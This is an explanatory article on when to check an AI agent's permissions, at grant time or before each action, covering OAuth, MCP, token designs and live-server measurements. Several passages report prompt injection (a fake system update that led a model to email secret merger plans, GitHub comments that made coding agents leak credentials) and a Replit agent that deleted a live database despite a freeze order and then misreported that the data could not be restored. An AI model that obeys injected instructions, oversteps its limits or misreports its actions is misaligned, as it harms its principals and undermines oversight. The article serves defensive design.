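# Checking an AI agent's permissions when access is granted or before each action: benefits, costs and failures

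## What does each approach check, and when?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps and chooses each step itself. Agents can search databases, edit files, send messages and pay out money. Somebody has to give an agent the authority to do these things, and other software has to enforce the limits of that authority. Grant-time authorization means deciding once, when the agent receives its access, what it may do until that access runs out. Execution-time authorization means that the system decides whether to allow each action immediately before carrying it out. A system can use both.

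The choice matters most when something changes while the agent is working. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers complaints and may refund up to $100 per order. At 10:00 the agent starts on a queue of forty complaints. By 10:30 it has paid twenty refunds, and the shop's manager notices signs of fraud and withdraws the permission. How many of the other twenty refunds still go out depends on when the payment system checks the agent's permission and what information it uses.

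### Identity, authority and credentials

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization settles whether the requester may do what it asks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, keep the two apart because they fail differently: an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. The shop's payment service may know for certain that a request comes from the refund agent and still be right to refuse it, because the amount is $500. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, in this case the shop. (Some authors, Surapani and colleagues among them, use the word more widely and count agents and tools as principals too.)

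A credential is a piece of data that a program presents to prove its identity or authority. An API key is a simple kind, a secret string that gives access to whoever holds it. OAuth, a family of standards for giving one program limited access to an account on another service, uses a narrower credential. Under *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the program that wants access gets an access token from an authorization server instead of using the account owner's password. The token has a scope, which is the set of operations and resources the grant covers, and a lifetime, or time-to-live, which is how long it stays valid without renewal. Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. In the shop, the manager approves the agent's access at 10:00, and the authorization server issues a token for refunds of up to $100 that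 lasts until 11:00.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, applies the OAuth roles to agents. The agent's software is the client, which presents the token, and the server that offers the tools is the resource server, which accepts it. However, *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reports a measurement of 7,973 reachable remote MCP servers, of which about 41% exposed tools with no authentication. A server that cannot identify the agent making a request cannot apply that agent's permissions, either when access is granted or before each action.

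An agent uses its access through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount of $80. The model only writes the request. The program around it runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take action.

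Because a separate program runs the function, designers can add a check before it runs. The component that decides whether the agent may take the action is called the decision point, and the component that blocks or allows the action is the enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues insist that the model's choice to call a tool never counts as the decision, and that the system should treat it as a proposal, one input among others. Designers must also decide what happens when the check cannot finish, perhaps because the decision point is offline. A system fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it allows it.

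### One refund, step by step

The effect of an action is the lasting change or disclosure it causes, here $80 leaving the shop's account. The commit point is the last moment before the effect when a system can still prevent it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) focuses on this point because an agent often reads an approval, prepares its request and commits some time later, when the approval may no longer be valid. The commit point for a payment is when the payment service records the transfer. For a confidential email, it is when the email is sent, because revoking the approval later cannot take the information back from the reader.

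The twenty-first refund passes through these moments:

| Moment | In the shop | What the system can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, 10:00 | The agent receives its one-hour token | Grant-time authorization: may this agent issue refunds up to $100? |
| Plan, 10:29 | The model reads a complaint and settles on an $80 refund | Nothing yet; a plan has no effect |
| Withdrawal, 10:30 | The manager ends the permission | |
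| Tool call, 10:31 | The model requests $80 for order 5512 | |
| Check | The enforcement point consults the decision point | Execution-time authorization: may the agent issue this refund now? |
| Commit point | The payment service is about to record the transfer | Commit-time authorization: is the refund still permitted as the transfer happens? |
| Effect | The customer has the money | Too late to withhold anything |

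With grant-time authorization alone, the payment service checks the token and finds that it is genuine, has not expired and allows an $80 refund. Unless the service also checks whether someone has revoked the token, it issues the refund. It may also issue the other nineteen refunds if the agent finishes the queue by 11:00.

With execution-time authorization, the decision point looks up the manager's current instructions at 10:31 and refuses because the permission has ended, so the agent issues no refund after the twentieth. But if the manager withdraws permission after the check approves a refund and before the payment service records the transfer, the refund goes through although nobody permits it any longer. The interval between a check and the action that relies on it, during which facts can change, is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It may last milliseconds, or until morning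 if the payment waits in a queue overnight.

Commit-time authorization is the strictest form of execution-time authorization. The permission check and the action's effect happen in one indivisible step, so permission cannot be withdrawn between them.

### Points on a range

Many designs fall between the one-hour token and the indivisible step. Engineers can compare them by their staleness window, which is the time, or number of actions, during which a system may act on authority that someone has already withdrawn. With the shop's token, the window can last up to an hour. A five-minute token would cut it to five minutes but would need renewing every five minutes.

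*Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, uses permits for single actions. Each permit contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action's contents. It can also set an earliest and latest time of use and be limited to one use. The component that executes the action must validate the permit at that time, and must request a new decision if the permit has expired. An operator can revoke a permit before it is used. *Faramesh* presents this as a way to avoid the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, but an expiry time by itself only limits the gap between the decision and the action. Before the permit expires, a revocation stops the action only if the executing component receives it before the action runs.

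The computer science lecture *Authorization you build* from UT Austin teaches a similar pattern for actions that a person approves. In its example, the approval lasts fifteen minutes, works once and covers one prepared operation. The program rechecks the facts the person relied on, such as the list of recipients, just before it acts. Exact-effect binding means tying an approval to only one operation, including its target and contents. For example, a bound approval for $80 on order 5512 does not cover $90, or order 5513. A system needs this precision as well as good timing, because a fresh approval can still be for the wrong operation.

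Another design uses leases, which are grants that the system keeps under review while the agent runs. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires a single, currently valid lease to cover the whole of each protected action. Suppose the shop's agent holds one lease that allows refunds up to $100 on any order and another that allows refunds of any size on damaged goods. Without the single-lease rule, the agent could combine the first lease's permission for any order with the second's permission for any amount, and refund $500 on goods that arrived intact.

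How often an agent presents its credential is a poor guide to where a system falls on this range. The earlier Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires the client to send its authorization with every web request, even within the same session. A server that checks only that the token is genuine, unexpired and broad enough in scope is still applying the decision made at 10:00, although checking every request resembles execution-time authorization. To make a new decision at 10:31, the server has to check the current facts, such as whether the manager still permits refunds and whether the customer has already had one for this order.

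### Older versions of the same choice

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists complete mediation among its eight design principles for protecting shared computers. This principle requires every access to pass through a check that cannot be bypassed. The paper advises designers to be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must then update every remembered result whenever somebody's authority changes. An access token is one such remembered result. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute rules, and said that they "serve best as warnings". By that standard, a token is acceptable if its designer has worked out what happens to it when the authority behind it changes.

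They also described the manager's dilemma, but with a file instead of the refunds. An owner revokes a user's access to the file while the user is working with it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. More frequent checks do not remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to decide what should happen to the half-finished work.

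The same paper distinguishes systems built on tickets from systems built on lists. In a ticket system, the guard accepts an unforgeable ticket as proof of its holder's authority. In a list system, the guard checks each visitor against a list of those who may enter. Removing a name from the list takes effect at the next lookup, but a ticket holder still has the ticket. An access token that a service accepts without a further lookup works like a ticket, and looking up the current rules before each action works like a list.

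Unix, the operating system on which Linux is modelled, combines the two approaches. When a program opens a file, the system checks whether the file's permissions allow the user access. If they do, the program receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, and later reads and writes use that number without a new check. In 2009 a user told the Linux kernel mailing list that a program could keep reading a file after the file's owner had changed its permissions, and called this a security hole. Wagner (2009) replied that this was "Unix working as designed". The Columbia University lecture slides *File Permissions* explain that Unix does this because checking once is more efficient than checking every time.

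NFS, a system for using files stored on another machine, is an exception. According to the Linux man-pages' *chmod(2)* entry, tightening the permissions of an NFS file immediately affects programs that already have it open, because the server that holds the file checks permissions, while the user's machine only keeps a record of the open file. The same change to a file on the user's own machine usually has no effect on programs that already have it open. This is a reason for the shop to put a check in the payment service, which holds the money, as well as in the software around the agent.

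Unix programmers also know the time-of-check to time-of-use gap well. In the textbook case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, so the program writes there instead, even though the check was correct when it ran.

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed checking permissions during use as well as before it. In classic access control, they wrote, the check comes first and access then continues "without any further checks". Their usage control model adds ongoing authorization, which repeats the check continuously or at intervals while the use lasts. For example, a system could keep checking for a revocation and end the use as soon as it found one, which they said was rarely implemented. The model also includes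 conditions, such as the time of day or a state of alert, and attributes that change through use, such as a prepaid balance. If the shop allowed its agent $2,000 of refunds a day, a token could carry that limit, but only a check that kept count could establish that the agent had already refunded $1,950.

Usage control fits activities that last, like playing a song. A refund happens too quickly to interrupt, but the agent's run lasts longer, and each tool call is a natural point to check its permissions again. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends usage control in this direction. Its check determines how much freedom of action the current evidence still justifies, rather than only whether a use may continue. Under such a scheme, at 10:30 the shop's agent might lose the power to pay refunds but still be allowed to draft them for a person to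 send.

### What agents change

Access control was developed for programs whose possible requests were specified in advance. Wei and Xiong argue that agents break this assumption because an agent's plan determines which permissions the task needs, and the plan changes during the task. Two plans for the same goal can need quite different permissions. For example, an agent asked for a report might draft it locally from approved records or send those records to an outside analysis service. If its grant covers both, it may disclose the records even though the task doesn't require it. The essay *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* argues that an organisation can give an employee a role with lasting permissions because it relies on the employee's judgment, but an agent with the same role receives more power than anyone intended.

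Wei and Xiong conclude that a system should check an agent's effects as they come up, and Surapani and colleagues favour a decision for each action over broad trust at the start. Both conclusions rest mainly on argument. Surapani and colleagues say that the underlying security principles are old, and Wei and Xiong have specified their model but have not yet measured it in operation.

Speed makes a broad grant more dangerous, because an agent can do great damage before anyone has time to revoke it. UT Austin's lecture describes an agent on the programming platform Replit that erased a live database of the company SaaStr in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported, "I destroyed months of your work in seconds," and wrongly said that the data could not be restored. The lecture attributes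 the loss to a freeze that was only an instruction the model could ignore, and to a single credential that gave access to both the development database and the live one. The command ran without a policy check or human review.

Agents can also run for a long time. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, notes that their tasks may span several systems and need more privileges as new information comes in. The July 2026 version of MCP therefore clarifies how a client should request a wider scope partway through a task, and how it can obtain a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Refresh tokens let an agent keep working after an access token expires, and during a longer run the facts behind the original grant are more likely to change.

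Finally, agents read text from strangers and may follow instructions they find in it, an attack called prompt injection. Wei and Xiong give the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob", which are only data but which an agent can treat as an instruction. Any complaint in the shop's queue could contain such an instruction. If one leads the agent to pay refunds that nobody is owed, the 10:00 token covers them just as it covered the legitimate ones. A check before each payment can compare the request with the shop's own order records, which the customer cannot change, but a false claim for $80 on a real order may still pass.

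## What can a single grant do well, and where does it fail?

The shop's payment service can check a grant-time token without contacting anyone. The authorization server signs the token with a private key, and the payment service uses the matching public key to confirm that the token is genuine and unaltered. It then compares the scope and expiry time written in the token with the request. One authorization decision covers all forty complaints, and the payment service can keep paying refunds even if the authorization server goes offline. (Some tokens are only random strings. A service usually has to look these up, and so loses part of the advantage.)

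A grant also limits the damage in advance. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job needs. Suppose the token lists the forty orders in the queue, allows up to $100 on each and expires after an hour. If the payment service accepts only one refund per order, the agent can lose the shop at most $4,000, however badly the model reasons and whatever the customers write. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give a simpler case in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on digital identity standards. An agent that only has to check a bank balance should have no permission to spend, so that it cannot spend money even if it tries.

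Withholding a permission protects against bad actions without anyone having to recognise them. A check before each refund needs a rule for telling good refunds from bad ones, and the rule may be wrong.

### Narrowing a token before passing it on

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. The simplest way to give the second agent access is to copy the first agent's token, but the copy carries all of the first agent's permissions. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to lending a friend your personal entry code for a night club. You cannot cancel the friend's access without cancelling your own, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. As they define it, delegation requires a permission that the owner can revoke separately and trace to the person or program that used it.

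Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let a holder add restrictions without going back to the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose the refund agent wants a second agent to handle only order 5512, up to $80. The payment service has a secret key K and has issued a token with the identifier *id*. The codes are:

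```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most $80")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order 5512 only")
```

The refund agent starts with *id* and s0. It computes s1 and s2 itself, then gives the second agent *id*, the text of both restrictions and s2. The second agent can add a further restriction in the same way, using s2 as the key. It cannot remove one, because that would require s0 or s1, which it cannot work out from s2. When the payment service receives the token, it repeats the calculation from K and checks that the final code matches the one in the token. It then tests the request against each restriction.

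A macaroon can therefore carry limits that the service tests when the token is used, including a deadline such as 10:35. But the service tests only the limits written into the token. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, for instance that the manager has not paused refunds. This catches later changes, but the check then depends on the other service. Only services that hold the secret key K can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures so that other services can verify a token without being able to issue one.

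Cryptography prevents the second agent from widening its permission, but it cannot show that the first agent chose the right limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that selects a scope from the meaning of the task and enforces it with macaroon tokens. If the selection step picks too broad a scope, the tokens still enforce that scope.

Some systems forbid holders from passing on their permissions. Bucci and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse, because a holder who needs help will share the password or relay the helper's requests, and either workaround hides who acted.

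### Binding a token to its holder

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A holder-bound token also requires proof that the presenter has a particular private key. One standard method is DPoP, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the software sends a signed statement that includes the time, the type of request and the web address it is calling. The payment service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log file can't produce a new statement without the private key.

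The DPoP statement leaves out the body of the request, where the refund amount would normally be, so anyone who can alter the body can still change $80 to $100. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a companion draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a real attack on a similar weakness. A system signed the permission and the request as separate documents, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The system's developers fixed this with one signature over both. Two newer token designs, ZCAP and UCAN, also have the holder sign the request and the delegation together.

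Holder binding protects against a thief who has only the token. It doesn't help if the thief also has the holder's key, or if an attacker persuades the agent to make the request itself. Designers can at least keep the key away from the model, which might reveal it if cleverly prompted. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation.

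### How the Model Context Protocol grants access

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorization optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its local environment. If a remote server supports authorization, the client first sends a request without a token, and the server replies with an error that points the client to the authorization server and usually lists the scope it needs. The user signs in through a browser and approves the access. The authorization server then returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token and perhaps a refresh token.

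Each token names the server it is for, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other. If the shop's agent also uses a mail server, its refund token won't work there. A server that calls another company's service must obtain a separate token and may not pass along the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding the client's token can bypass the first server's controls and make the second server's logs show the wrong source. The core specification still uses bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen token, but only at the server it names.

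Until recently, each employee of a company had to approve each MCP server separately. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that an extension for central control was stable and that its adopters included Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. Under this extension, an employee signs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. The client then asks the identity provider for a signed assertion for a particular MCP server. The identity provider issues or refuses the assertion according to the company's policy, which can depend on the groups the employee belongs to. The client exchanges the assertion for an access token at the MCP server's own authorization server. Under the underlying draft standard, the IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), that authorization server still decides whether to accept the assertion and what scope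 to give.

All of these decisions come before the first tool call. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the company's identity layer does not inspect what the agent does after it has a token. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page says that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a slower cutoff: because renewal needs no effort from the user, administrators can shorten token lifetimes, so a departed employee's access ends soon instead of "lingering on an old token". Anthropic's description fits tokens that a server checks locally, because the identity provider can immediately refuse to support a new token but cannot recall one already issued.

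### What the measurements of live servers found

Many servers don't require a grant at all. Wei and Xiong's figure of 41% comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team found 28,715 possible MCP servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one false match.

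| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row counts servers that let anyone see and call their tools, whether or not those tools reach anything valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of these open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer management system, which its operators had intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

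OAuth did not guarantee a sound grant either. Of the 2,428 servers that used it, 1,118 let new clients register automatically, and the researchers could test 119 of these from start to finish. All 119 had at least one flaw, and the team confirmed 325 flaws in total. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, so the result shows that flaws are common among servers open to outside testing but does not give a rate for all OAuth servers.

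Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers. In one type, an attacker registers a program with the server and lists their own web address as the destination for authorization codes. The attacker then sends a victim a link to the server's real approval page. If the victim approves, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a valid token. Because the token is genuine and was issued with the victim's approval, a later check on each action would let the attacker through unless its policy used other evidence, such as an unusual destination or amount.

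*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a figure that looks much worse, with 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8%, lacking OAuth. That group includes servers with fixed tokens and API keys, so the nearest figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, and the two studies chose their servers differently. More alarmingly, across 640 confirmed servers, the audit found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating system commands and required no credential. These servers need authentication before it is useful to discuss how often to check permissions.

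### Scope that is too broad

Even when a server does issue grants, their scope may not fit the task. Wei and Xiong describe how a restriction can be lost between systems. Suppose a person decides that an agent may send one summary to Alice. The credential records only that the agent may send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each component works as designed, but none limits the agent to one summary or to Alice.

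OAuth grants can also be more specific. Arcade.dev, a company that sells software for checking individual agent actions, acknowledges that an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can put a recipient, an amount or a particular resource into the grant. A shop that already knows its forty orders can use that precision. Open-ended tasks are harder. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays household bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, but nobody can list every bill for the next year, and the same permission might let the agent put the money into a risky investment.

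MCP's rules for choosing a scope can also lead to either narrow or broad grants. The protocol recommends starting with a small scope and asking for more when a request fails. But if the server's first refusal does not name a scope, the client requests every scope the server publishes. According to MCP's guidance, this is because a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes matter, so the authorization server and the user should decide. This works only if the server publishes a short list or the user reads a long one carefully. The same guidance warns server operators against publishing every possible scope.

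When an agent asks for more access later, the client combines the new scope with those it already had, so the agent doesn't lose a permission that another part of the task needs. But an agent that briefly needed to delete a file at 10:05 may still be able to delete files at 10:55, unless something narrows the token again.

An agent that inherits an employee's access starts with even more permissions. Arcade.dev cites a report by Oso, another authorization company, which found that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. Both companies benefit from concern about excess permissions, and an unused permission may still matter in an emergency. But an agent may try whatever its tools allow, including a payroll database that the employee has never opened and would be unlikely to open at random.

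### Replit: development work on the live database

In July 2025, a Replit agent with too much scope deleted the records in a live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent could still write to the database. He described the deletion on X.

A check before each command would have stopped the deletion if its policy had been to refuse any change to the live database during a freeze. The check would have had to run outside the model, detect that the freeze was in force and identify that the command would change live data. If it had only verified that the agent's credential allowed it to delete records, it would have let the command through, because the credential did allow that.

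Separating development from live data would also have prevented the loss. At the time, Replit's development environment and the live application shared one database, so an agent with write access for development could also change live data. UT Austin's lecture mistakenly describes two databases under a single credential. An agent whose credential reached only a separate development database could not have changed the live one, even if it ignored every instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company had begun to separate development and live databases automatically. He also announced work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

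If the agent had legitimately needed to update the live database before the freeze, a separate development database would not have been enough. Telling the model to stop did not withdraw its permission, so Lemkin would have needed to replace the credential partway through the project or use a check that blocked updates during the freeze.

### Authority that outlives its purpose

Even a narrow grant can last too long. Suppose the shop's agent finishes the fortieth and last complaint at 10:40, but its token works until 11:00. If the agent uses the token in those 20 minutes, the credential is valid and the policy check passes, even though the job that justified the grant is over. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this use of leftover authority "ghost execution".

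Checking more often does not solve this by itself. If the shop's decision point knows only that the agent may issue refunds, it will approve a refund at 10:45 just as it did at 10:15. Somebody has to record that the job has ended, and the decision point has to check that record. The paper distinguishes the lifetime of a credential from that of the mission it serves. For example, an automatic token renewal at 3 a.m. does not renew a mission that someone approved at 9 a.m. The paper finds that no widely adopted standard defines when a mission ends. One draft protocol, AAuth, has begun to include the mission as a separate object.

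A short lifetime is still useful because the grant ends even if nobody remembers to revoke it. It also means a service has to keep a record of a revoked permission only until that permission would have expired. But a short lifetime only approximates how long the agent needs access. If the queue takes seventy minutes, the token expires before the agent has finished, and a refresh token that keeps renewing it brings back the original problem.

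### Drift: stolen tokens that still worked

The features that make tokens convenient also help thieves. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with a stolen token can look legitimate to the server that receives them. It recommends short-lived access tokens. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a user's laptop, it also requires a new refresh token after each use. The authorization server can then detect when a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token.

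The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens shows how much data one set of stolen credentials can expose. Drift is a chat product for company websites, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. According to Salesloft, an attacker entered its account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attacker used these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

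The same thing could happen to an agent's tokens, although no language model chose these actions. Salesforce received genuine tokens with permission to read the records, so checking only the token's validity and scope before each request would have allowed the exports.

A more specific policy could have stopped much of the theft. Drift needed to look up particular customers during chats. Salesforce could have allowed these lookups and either refused bulk exports or required a person's approval for them. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, reported that the attacker exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, so the check would have had to work quickly. The policy would also have needed to limit the total number of records copied, because the attacker could still have tried to copy them one at a time.

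Better grants would also have helped. Google advised customers to reduce the scopes of connected applications and restrict which network addresses they could connect from. Holder-bound tokens would have been useless to an attacker who took only the tokens. But this attacker had reached Drift's cloud systems, and might have found there the private keys needed to use such tokens, unless Drift kept the keys in separate hardware. Even then, an attacker who stayed inside those systems might have been able to use the keys without copying them.

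### The confused deputy

An attacker doesn't need to steal a token if a trusted program will use its own authority on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. Bucci and colleagues illustrate it with a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Bob provides the compiler as a service that runs with his permissions. Alice chooses the source file and names the output file. Bob may write to a log that holds billing records, but Alice may only read it. If Alice names the log as her output file, the compiler overwrites the billing records, because it uses Bob's permission on a file that Alice chose.

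The compiler fails because it accepts a name from one person and applies another person's authority to it. Alice could instead send a permission with the name. Because she cannot supply permission to write to Bob's log, the compiler could not damage it for her. No central service has to make a later decision, provided the compiler uses only the permission that came with the request.

A confused deputy can also appear while a system is granting access. Some MCP servers act as intermediaries to another company's service and use one fixed ID there for all their clients. After a user approves the intermediary once, the other service may leave a cookie, a small record in the user's browser, and skip the approval step next time. An attacker can exploit this by registering a malicious client with the intermediary and sending the user a link. When the user opens it, the other service finds the cookie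 and skips the approval step, and the intermediary sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. MCP fixes the grant itself by requiring these intermediaries to get the user's approval for each client separately.

With an AI agent, the attacker can supply instructions as well as names. Arcade.dev describes demonstrations in mid-2026 in which researchers put instructions into comments and titles on GitHub. The coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot Agent read this text and exposed secret credentials, using tools they already had permission to use. A broad grant gives the attacker more permissions to exploit, but the attack can succeed with any permission the attacker finds useful.

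A check on each action is more likely to help when the attacker's request departs further from normal use. If the shop allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order, a complaint cannot persuade the agent to send money to a stranger, but a plausible false claim may still get a refund. Arcade.dev, which sells such checks, acknowledges that they limit the damage from injected instructions but do not detect them.

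### Does evaluation have to happen at execution?

The foundation's threat model is firmer. Its third axiom states that evaluation "must occur at execution, not issuance". Under a related axiom, a permission that is not evaluated at the moment of action is only a recommendation. Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that human employees used to close the gap between issuance and execution, because a person who loses authority partway through a task normally stops, while an agent continues unless something interrupts it.

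The draft sorts the failures into five kinds. Authority may be too broad, leave too little evidence of who granted it, go unenforced, rest on a compromised identity, or permit something other than what the person meant. The draft supports this mainly with argument and a few cases, and it does not compare systems that check permissions at different times.

Replit's remedy is a counterexample to the strong reading. A credential that cannot reach the live database keeps the agent out of it, even though nobody makes a new decision when the agent tries to use the credential. The attack on separately signed permissions and requests also had little to do with timing. Putting both documents under one signature fixed the weakness, and a new check at the moment of action would not have helped if it still treated them separately.

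The axiom is much stronger when the relevant facts can change after the grant. The paper focuses especially on whether the person behind an agent can still direct it. Suppose a man authorizes an agent to manage his investments and later has a stroke. His credentials remain valid, and he may be unable to revoke them. The paper calls for systems to track whether such a person is available, impaired or permanently incapacitated, and to pass authority to someone he chose in advance. A token issued before the stroke cannot contain that information. The paper leaves open who should have the power to declare him incapacitated, and a mistaken declaration could take control away from a healthy person.

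The paper concedes that ordinary revocation works well for clear changes, such as an employee leaving a company. It also concedes that a revocation and a request can always race each other, so a check at execution reduces the risk of stale authority but doesn't remove it.

A more defensible rule is to recheck, when the agent acts, any facts that can change after the grant and would alter the decision if they did. In the shop, the $100 limit and the list of forty orders can stay in the token, but the manager's permission and the refund history need rechecking.

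## How does a check before each action work?

When the refund agent requests $80 for order 5512 at 10:31, a system that checks each action must stop the request, put it in a standard form, find the policy that applies, reach a decision and enforce it before any money moves.

### Stopping the call outside the model

An agent framework is the program that runs a model's tool calls. Many frameworks let developers add a hook, which is code that the framework runs at a fixed point. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, an open specification that uses a hook before every tool call. The framework runs the tool only after the hook allows the call. The Open Agent Passport has versions for the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, and for LangChain and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents.

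The hook has to be outside the model because prompt injection can override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, tested this weakness with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They gave it an email tool and a set of classified files, and told it not to leak data. One file contained a fake system update, with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor and a claim that the company's security chief had approved. The agent sent the plans in all five trials.

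The team then enforced the restrictions in software outside the model, in three versions with five trials each, and the plans never left the company. In one version the agent read the plans and tried to email them anyway, and the software blocked all eight emails. In every trial, with or without enforcement, the agent also completed the legitimate task of emailing a colleague a summary of a quarterly report. The outside check blocks a forbidden email even when a trick works on the model. A newer model might have ignored the fake update, but a company that relied on this would have to test every new model against every new trick.

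Moving the check out of the model helps only if the agent cannot bypass it. Uchibeke assumes that the framework always calls the hook, and acknowledges that an attacker who controls the framework can skip it. An agent that can run its own commands might also contact the payment service directly. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) therefore puts the check for MCP tools in the server or in a gateway, a program that all requests to the server pass through. The agent's own software may check first, but the server cannot rely on the result.

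*Faramesh* goes further by making its permits compulsory for every action. Its developer tried several ways around this, such as calling a tool directly or reusing an old permit for a new action. Each was attempted at least 10,000 times, and the developer reports that none succeeded. But the paper also gives a "coverage" of 0.9987 with such attempts included, which by its own formula would mean that about 13 in every 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. The paper attributes the gap to deliberately injected test requests, but does not explain how this fits with the claim that all of them failed.

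### A standard form for the request

The same action can be written in many ways. A rule against using the word "deploy" with "production" would miss a request to "release" something to "prod". *Faramesh* therefore converts each request to a standard form before applying any policy. In its example, a sentence asking to deploy a payments service and two differently worded tool calls all become the same record, with the operation "deploy", the resource "payments" and the environment "production". The record also has fields for who is acting, which system the action affects and how far the damage could spread. The conversion discards the model's explanation for the action, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision.

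Someone still has to decide which requests mean the same thing. In *Faramesh*'s test, 10,000 inputs with controlled variations all produced the same hash, but this cannot show that the software would recognise a synonym its developers had left out. The software can also treat different requests as identical. One example in the paper removes a space from the end of an email, which is harmless, but removing trailing spaces from a program's source code could change what the program does.

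The payment service must also carry out the request in the form that the system checked. Suppose the agent leaves out the currency and the conversion fills in US dollars. If the payment service then uses the currency of the original order, the shop may pay 80 pounds after approving 80 dollars.

### Asking for a decision

The enforcement point now has a clear description of the refund and needs an answer from the decision point. Companies often buy these two components from different suppliers. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the exchange, called AuthZEN after the OpenID Foundation working group that produced it. For the refund, the request might contain:

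```
subject:   the shop's manager
action:    issue_refund, amount 80, currency USD
resource:  order 5512
context:   refund agent, 10:31
```

The subject is the person or program whose permission is being checked, and the context holds any other relevant facts. The decision point replies with true or false and can add reasons. If the reply is false, the enforcement point must block the action. The enforcement point can also send several questions in one message and have the decision point stop at the first refusal.

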